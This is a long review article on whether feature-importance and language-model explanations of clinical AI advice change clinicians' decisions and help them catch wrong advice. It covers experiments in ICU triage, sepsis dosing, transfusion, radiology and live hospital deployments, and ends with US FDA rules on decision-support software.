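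The physicians believed that they were using two AI systems, only one of which explained itself. In fact, both gave the same survival estimate for a given patient, and chance determined which one appeared. The researchers measured influence by weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{second estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

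A physician who changes an estimate from 40% to 50% after seeing advice of 60% has a weight on advice of 0.5. The median weight was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). In 30% of cases, the physician didn't change their estimate. In the rest, the median weight was 0.5, which suggests that many physicians chose the midpoint between their own estimate and the computer's.

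The typical shift was only 4 percentage points, but this could matter for borderline patients. The chance that a physician would admit a patient rose steeply with the physician's second estimate of survival, from 5% at an estimate of 30% to 95% at an estimate of 71%. Near the middle of that range, an estimate 4 points higher corresponded to an admission chance of about 64% instead of 50%.

The study is a seriously limited test of feature importance. The explanation was a chart of influential factors, but the researchers generated its values at random and invented some of the factors. Physicians later questioned some of the factors. A chart that accurately reflected the model might have had either more or less influence.

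Even so, when Laxar and colleagues asked the physicians at least seven months later how much they had trusted each system, those who could remember gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without. Their estimates at the time had shown no such preference.

### Blood products and a written clinical explanation

Explanations had a larger effect in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They made each decision twice, before and after seeing a model's advice. The advice showed the model's result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation in words. Each version came with six written cases, and the researchers varied the order.

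| Average score | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (weight on advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The acceptance figures are approximate because they combine published averages for faculty, fellows and residents. Based on these figures, SHAP accounts for about half of the total rise in acceptance and the written explanation for the rest. Clinicians who gave higher scores for trust, satisfaction and usability also tended to accept more of the advice.

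The effect of explanations varied widely between specialties. In emergency departments, the setting nearest to ICU triage, acceptance rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP and to 0.83 with the clinical explanation. In surgical departments, it rose from 0.48 to 0.50 with SHAP and to 0.58 with the clinical explanation, which could easily be due to chance. Faculty members started out much more sceptical than residents (0.34 against 0.51), but both groups reached 0.73 with the clinical explanation. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

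### Why acceptance is not accuracy

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood and the model recommends four. With a weight on advice of 0.50, the surgeon orders three units. With 0.73, the order is about three and a half. The more persuasive explanation improves the decision if the patient needs four units and worsens it if the patient needs two. The weight on advice is the same in both cases because its formula doesn't include how many units the patient needs.

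Other researchers sometimes lose this distinction when they cite such results. *Reverse Probing* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, credits Hur and colleagues with showing that natural language explanations "outperform raw SHAP scores for clinical decision-making", apparently referring to the blood-product experiment. That experiment showed that clinicians accepted more advice when they had a written explanation as well as SHAP values. It did not test whether their decisions were better, or whether the text alone would have had the same effect.

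High acceptance of AI advice can even be a bad sign. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians complex sepsis cases for which five specialists had already rated every treatment option. The experiment compared ways of presenting advice, none of which included a feature-importance chart. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the top-rated options in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the recommendation would have lowered that to 31.8%.

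Physicians who saw the model's recommendations did better than the model partly by adapting its advice. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor, and these plans were far more likely to be top-rated than plans further away. A simple measure of agreement would count these adapted plans as rejections. Physicians without advice chose a top-rated option 47.1% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the rate for physicians with a recommendation (p = 0.077).

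### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Decision | Explanation | Effect of the explanation on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | Sepsis doses | Five features typical of the patient's group | Fluid shift of 85 ml/h instead of 90 |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Sepsis treatment | SHAP chart for the patient's group | Agreement stayed near 42% |
| Laxar and colleagues | Survival estimate for ICU triage | Chart with random values | Weight on advice of 0.31 instead of 0.35 |
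| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | Blood products | SHAP, then SHAP with clinical text | Weight on advice rose from 0.50 to 0.61 and 0.73 |

Whether an explanation changes a clinician's decision probably depends in large part on the type of explanation. In two of the three ICU studies, the list or chart explained how the model had grouped the patient, not the advice itself, and in the third it contained made-up numbers. None gave doctors a good reason to change a dose or a survival estimate. The clinical text in the blood-product study was meant to supply that kind of reason.

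The studies also involved different decisions. Doctors disagree about how much fluid to give in sepsis, and many of those who thought aloud had firm habits that they trusted more than any model. Choosing a blood product before surgery may leave less room for such habits, but no study has directly compared the two tasks.

The choice of outcome also matters, because weight on advice captures a clinician moving halfway toward the advice, which exact agreement misses. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the Vienna study used weight on advice and still found no benefit. Its researchers planned their sample size to detect a difference of 0.2, nearly twice what SHAP added in the blood-product study. They could therefore have missed an effect as small as the one in that study, though their result pointed slightly in the opposite direction.

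Part of the advantage of clinical text may come from the text format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler importance method among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted the simpler method more, but this seemed to reflect a preference for text over charts. The participants were not practising clinicians, and the study measured opinions, but it suggests comparing clinical text with a control that presents the same SHAP values as sentences, with no added medical reasoning.

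### What clinicians say about their own decisions

Two of the ICU studies also seem at first to disagree about whether clinicians know what influences them. Nagendran and colleagues found no link between clinicians' ratings and their behaviour, and concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. In the Vienna study, physicians' estimates of how much the software had influenced them correlated strongly with the weight they actually gave its advice (r = 0.81).

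The two groups answered different questions, though. The Vienna physicians rated the influence of the software as a whole, which they could judge by remembering how often they had changed their estimates. The sepsis doctors rated the usefulness of the explanation, and to know its effect they would have had to imagine what they would have done with the advice alone. Clinicians may be good at judging the software's overall influence but poor at judging what the explanation adds. This fits the Vienna physicians' later recollection of trusting the system with explanations more, although it had influenced them no more than the other system.

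Radiology provides similar evidence. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected how much radiologists relied on AI, largely without their realising it. The paper also cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians could express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it.

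Explanations don't reliably improve clinicians' ratings either. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding explanations made no significant difference to clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding. To find out whether an explanation changes triage decisions, a hospital therefore has to record the decisions clinicians make with and without it.

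### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write an explanation for every patient. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations make diagnoses more accurate. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no help, and the others saw output from GPT-4, an old model by then, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

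Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Yet the groups rated the help they received as similarly useful, another sign that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

Better advice may account for some of the gain. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% when it gave just a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every answer format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with just a diagnosis, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. This check leaves out the cases where the formats differed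 most, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. Diagnosing a scan with no time limit also differs greatly from deciding who gets an ICU bed.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large study that included clinicians, found that text explanations led to severe over-reliance, but could help when combined with visual ones.

Other researchers have used language models to turn SHAP values into plain sentences. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, participants rated the clarity of such a system's explanations at 8.09 on average, compared with 6.39 for a system that showed technical SHAP output. These ratings don't show whether the explanations changed anyone's decisions. The paper also claims that the sentences helped clinicians grasp "the causal reasoning behind the model's predictions", but rewriting SHAP values in plain language adds no evidence about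 causes. It may make clinicians more likely to mistake the values for causes, because a sentence such as "high oxygen needs are driving this patient's risk" sounds like a statement about the patient's illness.

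## Do importance explanations help clinicians notice a wrong model?

Developers often present feature-importance charts as a safety measure, arguing that a clinician who sees what a model relied on can recognise and reject bad advice. This would reduce over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Several experiments have tested explanations by giving clinicians deliberately bad advice. The explanations helped little or not at all, and sometimes could not have helped because nothing in them pointed to the error.

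### Which errors a chart can reveal

A chart exposes an error only if the error makes some part of the chart look odd to the reader.

| What is wrong | What the chart shows |
|---|---|
| The model relies on something irrelevant, such as the patient's record number | A long bar for the irrelevant feature |
| The model treats a danger sign, such as a very high fever, as protective | A bar pointing the wrong way, if the chart shows direction |
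| Someone typed a heart rate of 180 instead of 80 | A long bar for heart rate, with the wrong value beside it if the chart prints values |
| The model gives sensible features the wrong weights | Bars that probably look normal |
| The model never received an important fact | No bar for that fact |

A missing fact is especially hard to spot in a SHAP chart because the bars always add up to the full difference between the prediction and the baseline, even when the model lacks relevant information. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally but still has a normal heart rate and blood pressure, and the model has only the vital signs. The chart correctly shows the normal readings lowering the predicted risk. A clinician who suspects the bleed has to remember that the model had no information about it.

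Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. In their example, an AI's answer is that a maze has a way through, and its explanation is the route, so anyone can trace the route and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of important features rarely allows such a check. At best, it reveals a glaring mismatch between how the model decided and how it should have. Otherwise, readers may simply take reassurance from sensible features and explain away odd ones.

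Their table of published experiments includes 18 tests of feature importance. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in only one of them, and in that test, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did too. Outperforming both is a demanding standard, and an explanation could help people catch some errors without meeting it. Still, the argument is discouraging for ICU triage, because nobody can check at the bedside whether a patient will need intensive care.

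### Two patients who should not have gone home

The experiment closest to ICU triage studied hospital admission in general. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues asked 23 doctors, nurses and other professionals whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and covid-19. Each case came with advice from CORONET, a real tool that scores the likely severity of covid-19 from 0 to 3 and recommends admission above 1. For the first five patients, participants saw only the advice and the score. For the other five, they also saw SHAP bars and a scatterplot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes.

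CORONET wrongly recommended discharge for one patient in each set. Daniel, in the score-only set, had received chemotherapy for lymphoma three days earlier. He had kidney problems and tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood faster than the body can clear them. Christine, in the set with explanations, needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy. CORONET's recommendations are based only on the severity of covid-19, so they did not account for either emergency.

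Fifteen of the 23 participants sent Daniel home, and 11 sent Christine home. When the tool's advice was right, participants made the right decision nearly 90% of the time.

The explanation may not be why participants did better with Christine, because the two patients had different emergencies and everyone saw Daniel first. The gap could also be chance. The same people judged both patients, so the strongest evidence of a difference would be if four people failed only with Daniel and nobody failed only with Christine. Even then, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. The study also had no cases without the tool, so it can't show how many participants would have missed these emergencies on their own.

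Nearly half the participants in the study discharged Christine with the SHAP bars in front of them. Those bars could explain only how CORONET had assessed her covid-19. The scatterplot showed that the tool makes mistakes, since some patients with scores in the discharge range had died, but it could not show that Christine's score was one of them.

The participants' own reports were mixed. Thirteen of the 23 said the explanations did not change their understanding of when and why the tool gives wrong recommendations, and another 17% said they understood this less well than before. When the tool agreed with their initial decision, 22% felt more reassured with the explanation than with the score alone, but 35% felt less reassured.

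Explanations may also lead clinicians to accept a tool's advice more quickly. Participants who followed the advice took a median of 48 seconds per case with the score alone and 38 seconds with the explanation. Those who went against it took 61 seconds with the score alone and 84 with the explanation, though this increase was not statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that the explanation reassured people who already agreed with the tool and made the others think for longer. But the cases with explanations always came last, when participants knew the format and may have been losing interest. Nine of them decided about all ten patients in less than six minutes total.

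Before the experiment, 22 of the 23 participants said they wanted to know how uncertain the model was. Slightly fewer wanted to know which features contributed to its prediction. CORONET doesn't report its uncertainty. Reporting it might not have saved Christine, because a model can predict mild covid-19 with high confidence even when it has no data on the patient's chemotherapy.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ICU

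ICU doctors did much better at catching extreme drug doses. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 of them in a simulation suite at Imperial College London, with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

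Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones with far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was to increase the vasopressor dose dramatically for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract says that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior or second opinion instead of stopping the advice. Including them is reasonable because a colleague would probably have stopped the dose, but it assumes a colleague is available.

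These results show that most ICU doctors can recognise an extreme dose. They don't show that explanations helped, because every recommendation came with explanations. The doctors had also just chosen their own doses, so they could spot an extreme recommendation by comparison. A triage model's mistakes may be less obvious than a huge vasopressor dose, since an estimated risk of 15% can look plausible for a patient whose real risk is 40%.

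The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the explanations did not describe a real model. The screen showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives;
- how the change in dose would affect the predicted risk of death;
- the five most important features;
- the three past cases that had influenced the AI most.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used recordings from the doctors' eye-tracking glasses to test whether explanations helped the doctors work out what was wrong. If they did, the doctors should have looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. The researchers counted fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen as a whole received an average of 962 fixations when the advice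 was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Only 19 of the 38 doctors had usable recordings, too few to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. Fixations are also an indirect measure, because a doctor may need only a glance to see that a bar makes no sense. But the recordings show no sign that doctors used the explanations to investigate bad advice. The doctors also didn't look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor, which suggests that many had already made up their minds.

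The feature-importance panel attracted the least attention of the four explanations relative to its size. The panel of past cases attracted the most, even though doctors rated it the least useful. As in their earlier dosing experiment, Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' ratings of explanations predicted their behaviour poorly.

### Biased models for respiratory failure

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) directly compared wrong advice with and without an explanation for the same kind of case, which neither of the previous studies did. It tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.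 Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. Of those six, three came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The study randomly assigned participants to see explanations or not.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
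| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy several times more than the good predictions raised it. With explanations, accuracy under the biased model was 2.3 points higher, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have had no effect or prevented more than half of the drop in accuracy, but they clearly did not prevent all of it.

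University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its explanations were heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray it had used, rather than lists of variables. The heatmap highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. According to the university, the US Food and Drug Administration wants developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. Here clinicians could see evidence of the faulty logic, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

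A bar labelled "age" would be easier to read than a coloured patch over the collarbones, but it might not be a better warning. Older people get pneumonia more often, so a long bar for age would look reasonable to most doctors. The fault was that the model used only age, and to catch it a clinician would have to notice that the other bars were missing or very short.

### A feature list with the wrong antidepressant

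An older experiment tested feature lists shown with wrong advice, though the decision was far from ICU triage. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). One in three recommendations was a drug the specialists had rated a worst choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

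Clinicians who saw no recommendation scored 0.357 on average. The table shows how they scored with each type of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four important features from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

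When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians scored lowest with the feature list, the only explanation type with a score significantly below the one without AI. There is no sign that the list helped them reject the wrong drug. But this doesn't prove that it made bad advice more harmful, because its confidence interval (0.214 to 0.310) overlaps the one for a wrong recommendation with no explanation (0.250 to 0.345).

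Unlike with the bars for Christine, clinicians shown these explanations had the information to catch the errors, because each patient description included a reason to avoid certain drugs. A list of features from the patient's history can be accurate and relevant without showing that the drug is unsuitable. The prescribing rules came closer to letting clinicians check the advice, since they listed which drugs suited or didn't suit patients with particular symptoms or conditions. Wrong recommendations also had the highest score when shown with these rules, although the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

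### Which clinicians benefit

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They estimated first on their own, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the model's training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. These averages could hide large differences between participants.

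Some participants did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who benefited, though ten people are too few to rule out a link.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which they define as relying on the model when its estimate is better than one's own and not when it is worse. Participants did this 66% of the time with predictions alone and 69% with explanations, again not a significant difference. Their confidence in their estimates rose slightly but significantly. If confidence grows faster than the ability to tell good advice from bad, clinicians may become less willing to question the model.

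The quality of an explanation may matter most for less experienced clinicians. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses and explains them with a relative of SHAP that also scores pairs of features. Eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommendation, and 0.89 with the recommendation and explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The four junior clinicians were significantly more accurate with the full system than without AI, while the four senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed.

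In ten more cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with nonsense by shuffling the features and their contributions. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for the junior clinicians. The experiment doesn't show why. Clinicians may have believed the nonsense, or they may have recognised it and wrongly rejected a good dose, since only the explanations were faulty. A clinician who gave a good dose but felt less sure would also have scored lower, because the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence.

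Junior doctors in the Imperial simulation guarded against unsafe advice by asking for a second opinion, which they did in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for senior doctors. They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations on their own, but the two groups did about equally well when requests for help were counted.

### Why some reviews find a benefit

Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable to explanations than the experiments with planted errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, most of them about interpreting scans and other diagnostic tests. Of the 53 that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported extra mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven reported both. One of the benefits was that clinicians found a model's output easier to interpret, which is much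 easier to achieve than helping them catch its mistakes.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) covers only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of the thirteen that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained wrong advice, as supporters of explanations hope they will.

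The studies disagree partly because the AI is wrong more often in some experiments than in others, and a more persuasive explanation helps only when the advice is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures this effect, although it tested a language model's answers with and without a supporting citation, not importance charts. When the 46 physicians had started with a wrong answer, they switched to the model's correct one 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. When they had started with the right answer, they resisted the model's wrong one 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% of the time with one.

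Consider only the cases where either the physician or the model is right, and let *q* be the share in which it is the model. The share of correct final decisions is then

$$q \times \text{(correct advice adopted)} + (1-q) \times \text{(wrong advice resisted)}$$

If the model is right in 80% of these cases, the share of correct decisions is 46% without citations and 69% with them. If it is right in only 30%, the share is 75% without citations and 48% with them. The two shares are equal when the model is right in 57% of cases. Two experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation just because one used a more accurate model. The answers with citations may also have been more convincing in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole difference.

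An explanation can also add little because the model is already accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

The best evidence that information about a model's features can help people correct it comes from business forecasting. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports online experiments in which participants predicted product demand and sometimes had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had this extra information, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they did.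 Information about the algorithm's features reduced their prediction error by 25%, because it helped them judge when to depart from the algorithm's predictions.

Clinicians deciding about an ICU bed are often in the same position, since they can see and ask about things that a model's inputs leave out. The forecasting result may not carry over to them, but it suggests that feature information could be useful without importance scores. The professionals who sent Christine home needed to know that CORONET did not account for emergencies caused by cancer treatment. They could have learned this from a sentence on the screen, but not from the length of a SHAP bar.

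## What is known from live use, and should explanations be required?

Some hospitals already show staff the main factors behind a model's advice during routine care. Two published studies of US systems, one for emergency triage and one for sepsis, cover thousands of patients. In both, care seemed to improve after the hospitals started using the system, but neither study can show whether the explanations contributed. Lawmakers have still had to decide what clinicians and patients should be told.

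### An emergency triage tool in three departments

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three emergency departments in one US health system introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. When a patient arrives, the tool estimates the risk of critical care (death in hospital or ICU admission), of emergency surgery, and of admission to any hospital bed. Its inputs are age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems.

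The software turns these risks into a recommended triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A high enough risk of critical care or surgery leads to level 1 or 2, and the risk of hospital admission separates levels 3 to 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a plain-language explanation that the software generates from the patient's SHAP values. The nurse can choose a different level.

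Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before and after the tool arrived at each site. The first row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other levels from the total:

| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

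Nearly all the change was among less urgent patients. Nurses moved many patients out of the middle level, where waits are long, and into the levels that qualify for fast-track treatment. The number of patients in the two most urgent levels hardly changed, although they may not have been the same patients. Most patients who need an ICU bed should be in those two levels, so we can learn little about ICU triage from these figures.

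The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. Their paper, an economic analysis, estimates that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million or $0.9 million, depending on how one counts costs. It refers readers to an earlier report for patient outcomes. Levin works for the diagnostics company Danaher.

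### A sepsis alert in San Diego

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER, a neural network that two emergency departments at UC San Diego began using in December 2022. Every hour, it estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. If the risk is above a threshold, an alert with the model's "top reasons" appears when the nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. A chat button in the alert connects the nurse to the doctor.

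The researchers set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. Earlier work had found that about one in five alerts was correct at that setting, so nurses had to pick out the real cases from mostly false alarms. A good explanation might help them do this. The nurses received 235 alerts a month in total and notified a doctor for about 55% of them.

The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 of them in the 23 months before the alert and 1,152 in the five months after. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. Boussina and colleagues estimate that mortality in the later period would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%), so they credit the system with a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 fewer deaths.

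More than half of that reduction comes from the estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible, because the later period ran from December to April and patients with sepsis do worse in winter. But the result depends on how well the statistical model estimated that rise. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

More patients than expected received the full set of recommended early sepsis care (53.4%, against an expected 48.4%), a change that could save lives. About as many as expected went to the ICU (31.8%, against an expected 32.5%), so there is no clear sign that the alert affected ICU admission.

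Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. For a typical 80-year-old man, the estimated time from triage to antibiotics was 7.7 hours in that case and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Boussina and colleagues see this as a plausible way for the alert to have saved lives. However, nurses presumably chose to notify a doctor when patients looked infected, and doctors would have treated many of those patients quickly anyway.

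The study's definition of sepsis may also bias the result. Patients counted as septic only if their organ function had worsened and doctors had taken blood cultures and given at least four days of antibiotics. An alert that prompts doctors to test and treat milder cases could add likely survivors to the group, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. The departments recorded 7.2 such patients a day before the alert began and 7.9 after. Winter infections could account for the increase, and the typical severity score and lactate level did not change, so this bias is probably small. The study did not examine patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

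Boussina and colleagues also mention results from other sepsis systems. A five-site study linked TREWS to lower mortality when a clinician confirmed the alert, but that study was not randomised either. A small randomised trial of another algorithm in 142 patients found fewer deaths and shorter stays.

### Why the explanation cannot take the credit

Along with a list of reasons, nurses in San Diego got the prediction itself, a prompt to act on it, a quick way to reach a doctor, and months of teaching and feedback about sepsis. Any of these other changes could have improved care.

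Let *D*₀ be the death rate without the system, *D*₁ the rate with everything except the reasons, and *D*₂ the rate with the reasons as well. Then

$$\underbrace{D_0 - D_2}_{\text{benefit of the whole system}} = \underbrace{(D_0 - D_1)}_{\text{benefit without the reasons}} + \underbrace{(D_1 - D_2)}_{\text{benefit added by the reasons}}$$

The study estimated *D*₀ at 11.4% and observed a *D*₂ of 9.5%, but nobody measured *D*₁. If *D*₁ is also 9.5%, the reasons added nothing. If it is 10.5%, they account for about half the benefit. If it is 9.0%, they did harm, perhaps because nurses dismissed some real cases whose listed reasons looked weak. The published results fit all three possibilities.

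Randomising patients or hospitals to the whole system or to usual care would account for winter, staffing changes and other differences between the two periods. It still would not measure *D*₁, because every alert would come with reasons. The triage tool has the same problem, because nurses always saw the recommended level and the explanation together.

### A trial that would isolate the explanation

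To measure what the explanation adds, a hospital would need to use the same model, threshold and alert for everyone and randomize whether the explanation appears. The Vienna triage experiment made this comparison on paper records, though with made-up explanations. In live care, the main difficulty is choosing an outcome that a trial of realistic size can measure.

Mortality is a poor choice. For a trial with the usual error rates (a 5% significance level and 80% power), the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

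$$n = \frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the outcome rates in the two groups. Suppose the reasons account for about a quarter of COMPOSER's estimated benefit and lower mortality from 10.0% to 9.5%. The trial would need about 55,000 patients with sepsis in each group. The two San Diego departments see about 2,900 a year, so they would need 38 years.

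Decisions are much easier to study. If the reasons raised the share of alerts that nurses pass on to a doctor from 55% to 60%, a trial could detect this with about 1,530 alerts per group, or 13 months of alerts in San Diego. But the extra alerts could be false alarms, so the trial would have to check whether nurses passed on more of the real cases and fewer of the others. With only about 47 real cases a month, detecting the same five-point change among them would take more than five years in San Diego, or about a year with six health systems of that size.

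Staff may also learn from the explanations. A nurse who sees on Monday that a rising breathing rate triggered an alert may look for the same sign on Tuesday, when an alert comes without an explanation. Assigning whole departments to one version would reduce this problem, but the trial would have to be larger because patients treated by the same team tend to have similar outcomes.

A trial in ICU triage could count patients whom the intensivist turned down as too well but who needed emergency ICU admission within a day, and patients who were admitted but never needed organ support. Neither count measures mistakes perfectly, since a patient can deteriorate unpredictably or benefit from close monitoring alone. Counting both would show whether an explanation improved the choice of patients or just made doctors admit more or fewer of them.

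### What US rules ask for

In 2016, the US Congress excluded clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation as one, if the software meets four criteria. The fourth is that it is intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the criteria in guidance that is not legally binding. It published the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January.

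For most ICU triage tools, the urgency of the decision matters more than the quality of the explanation. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that people are more likely to rely too much on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently.

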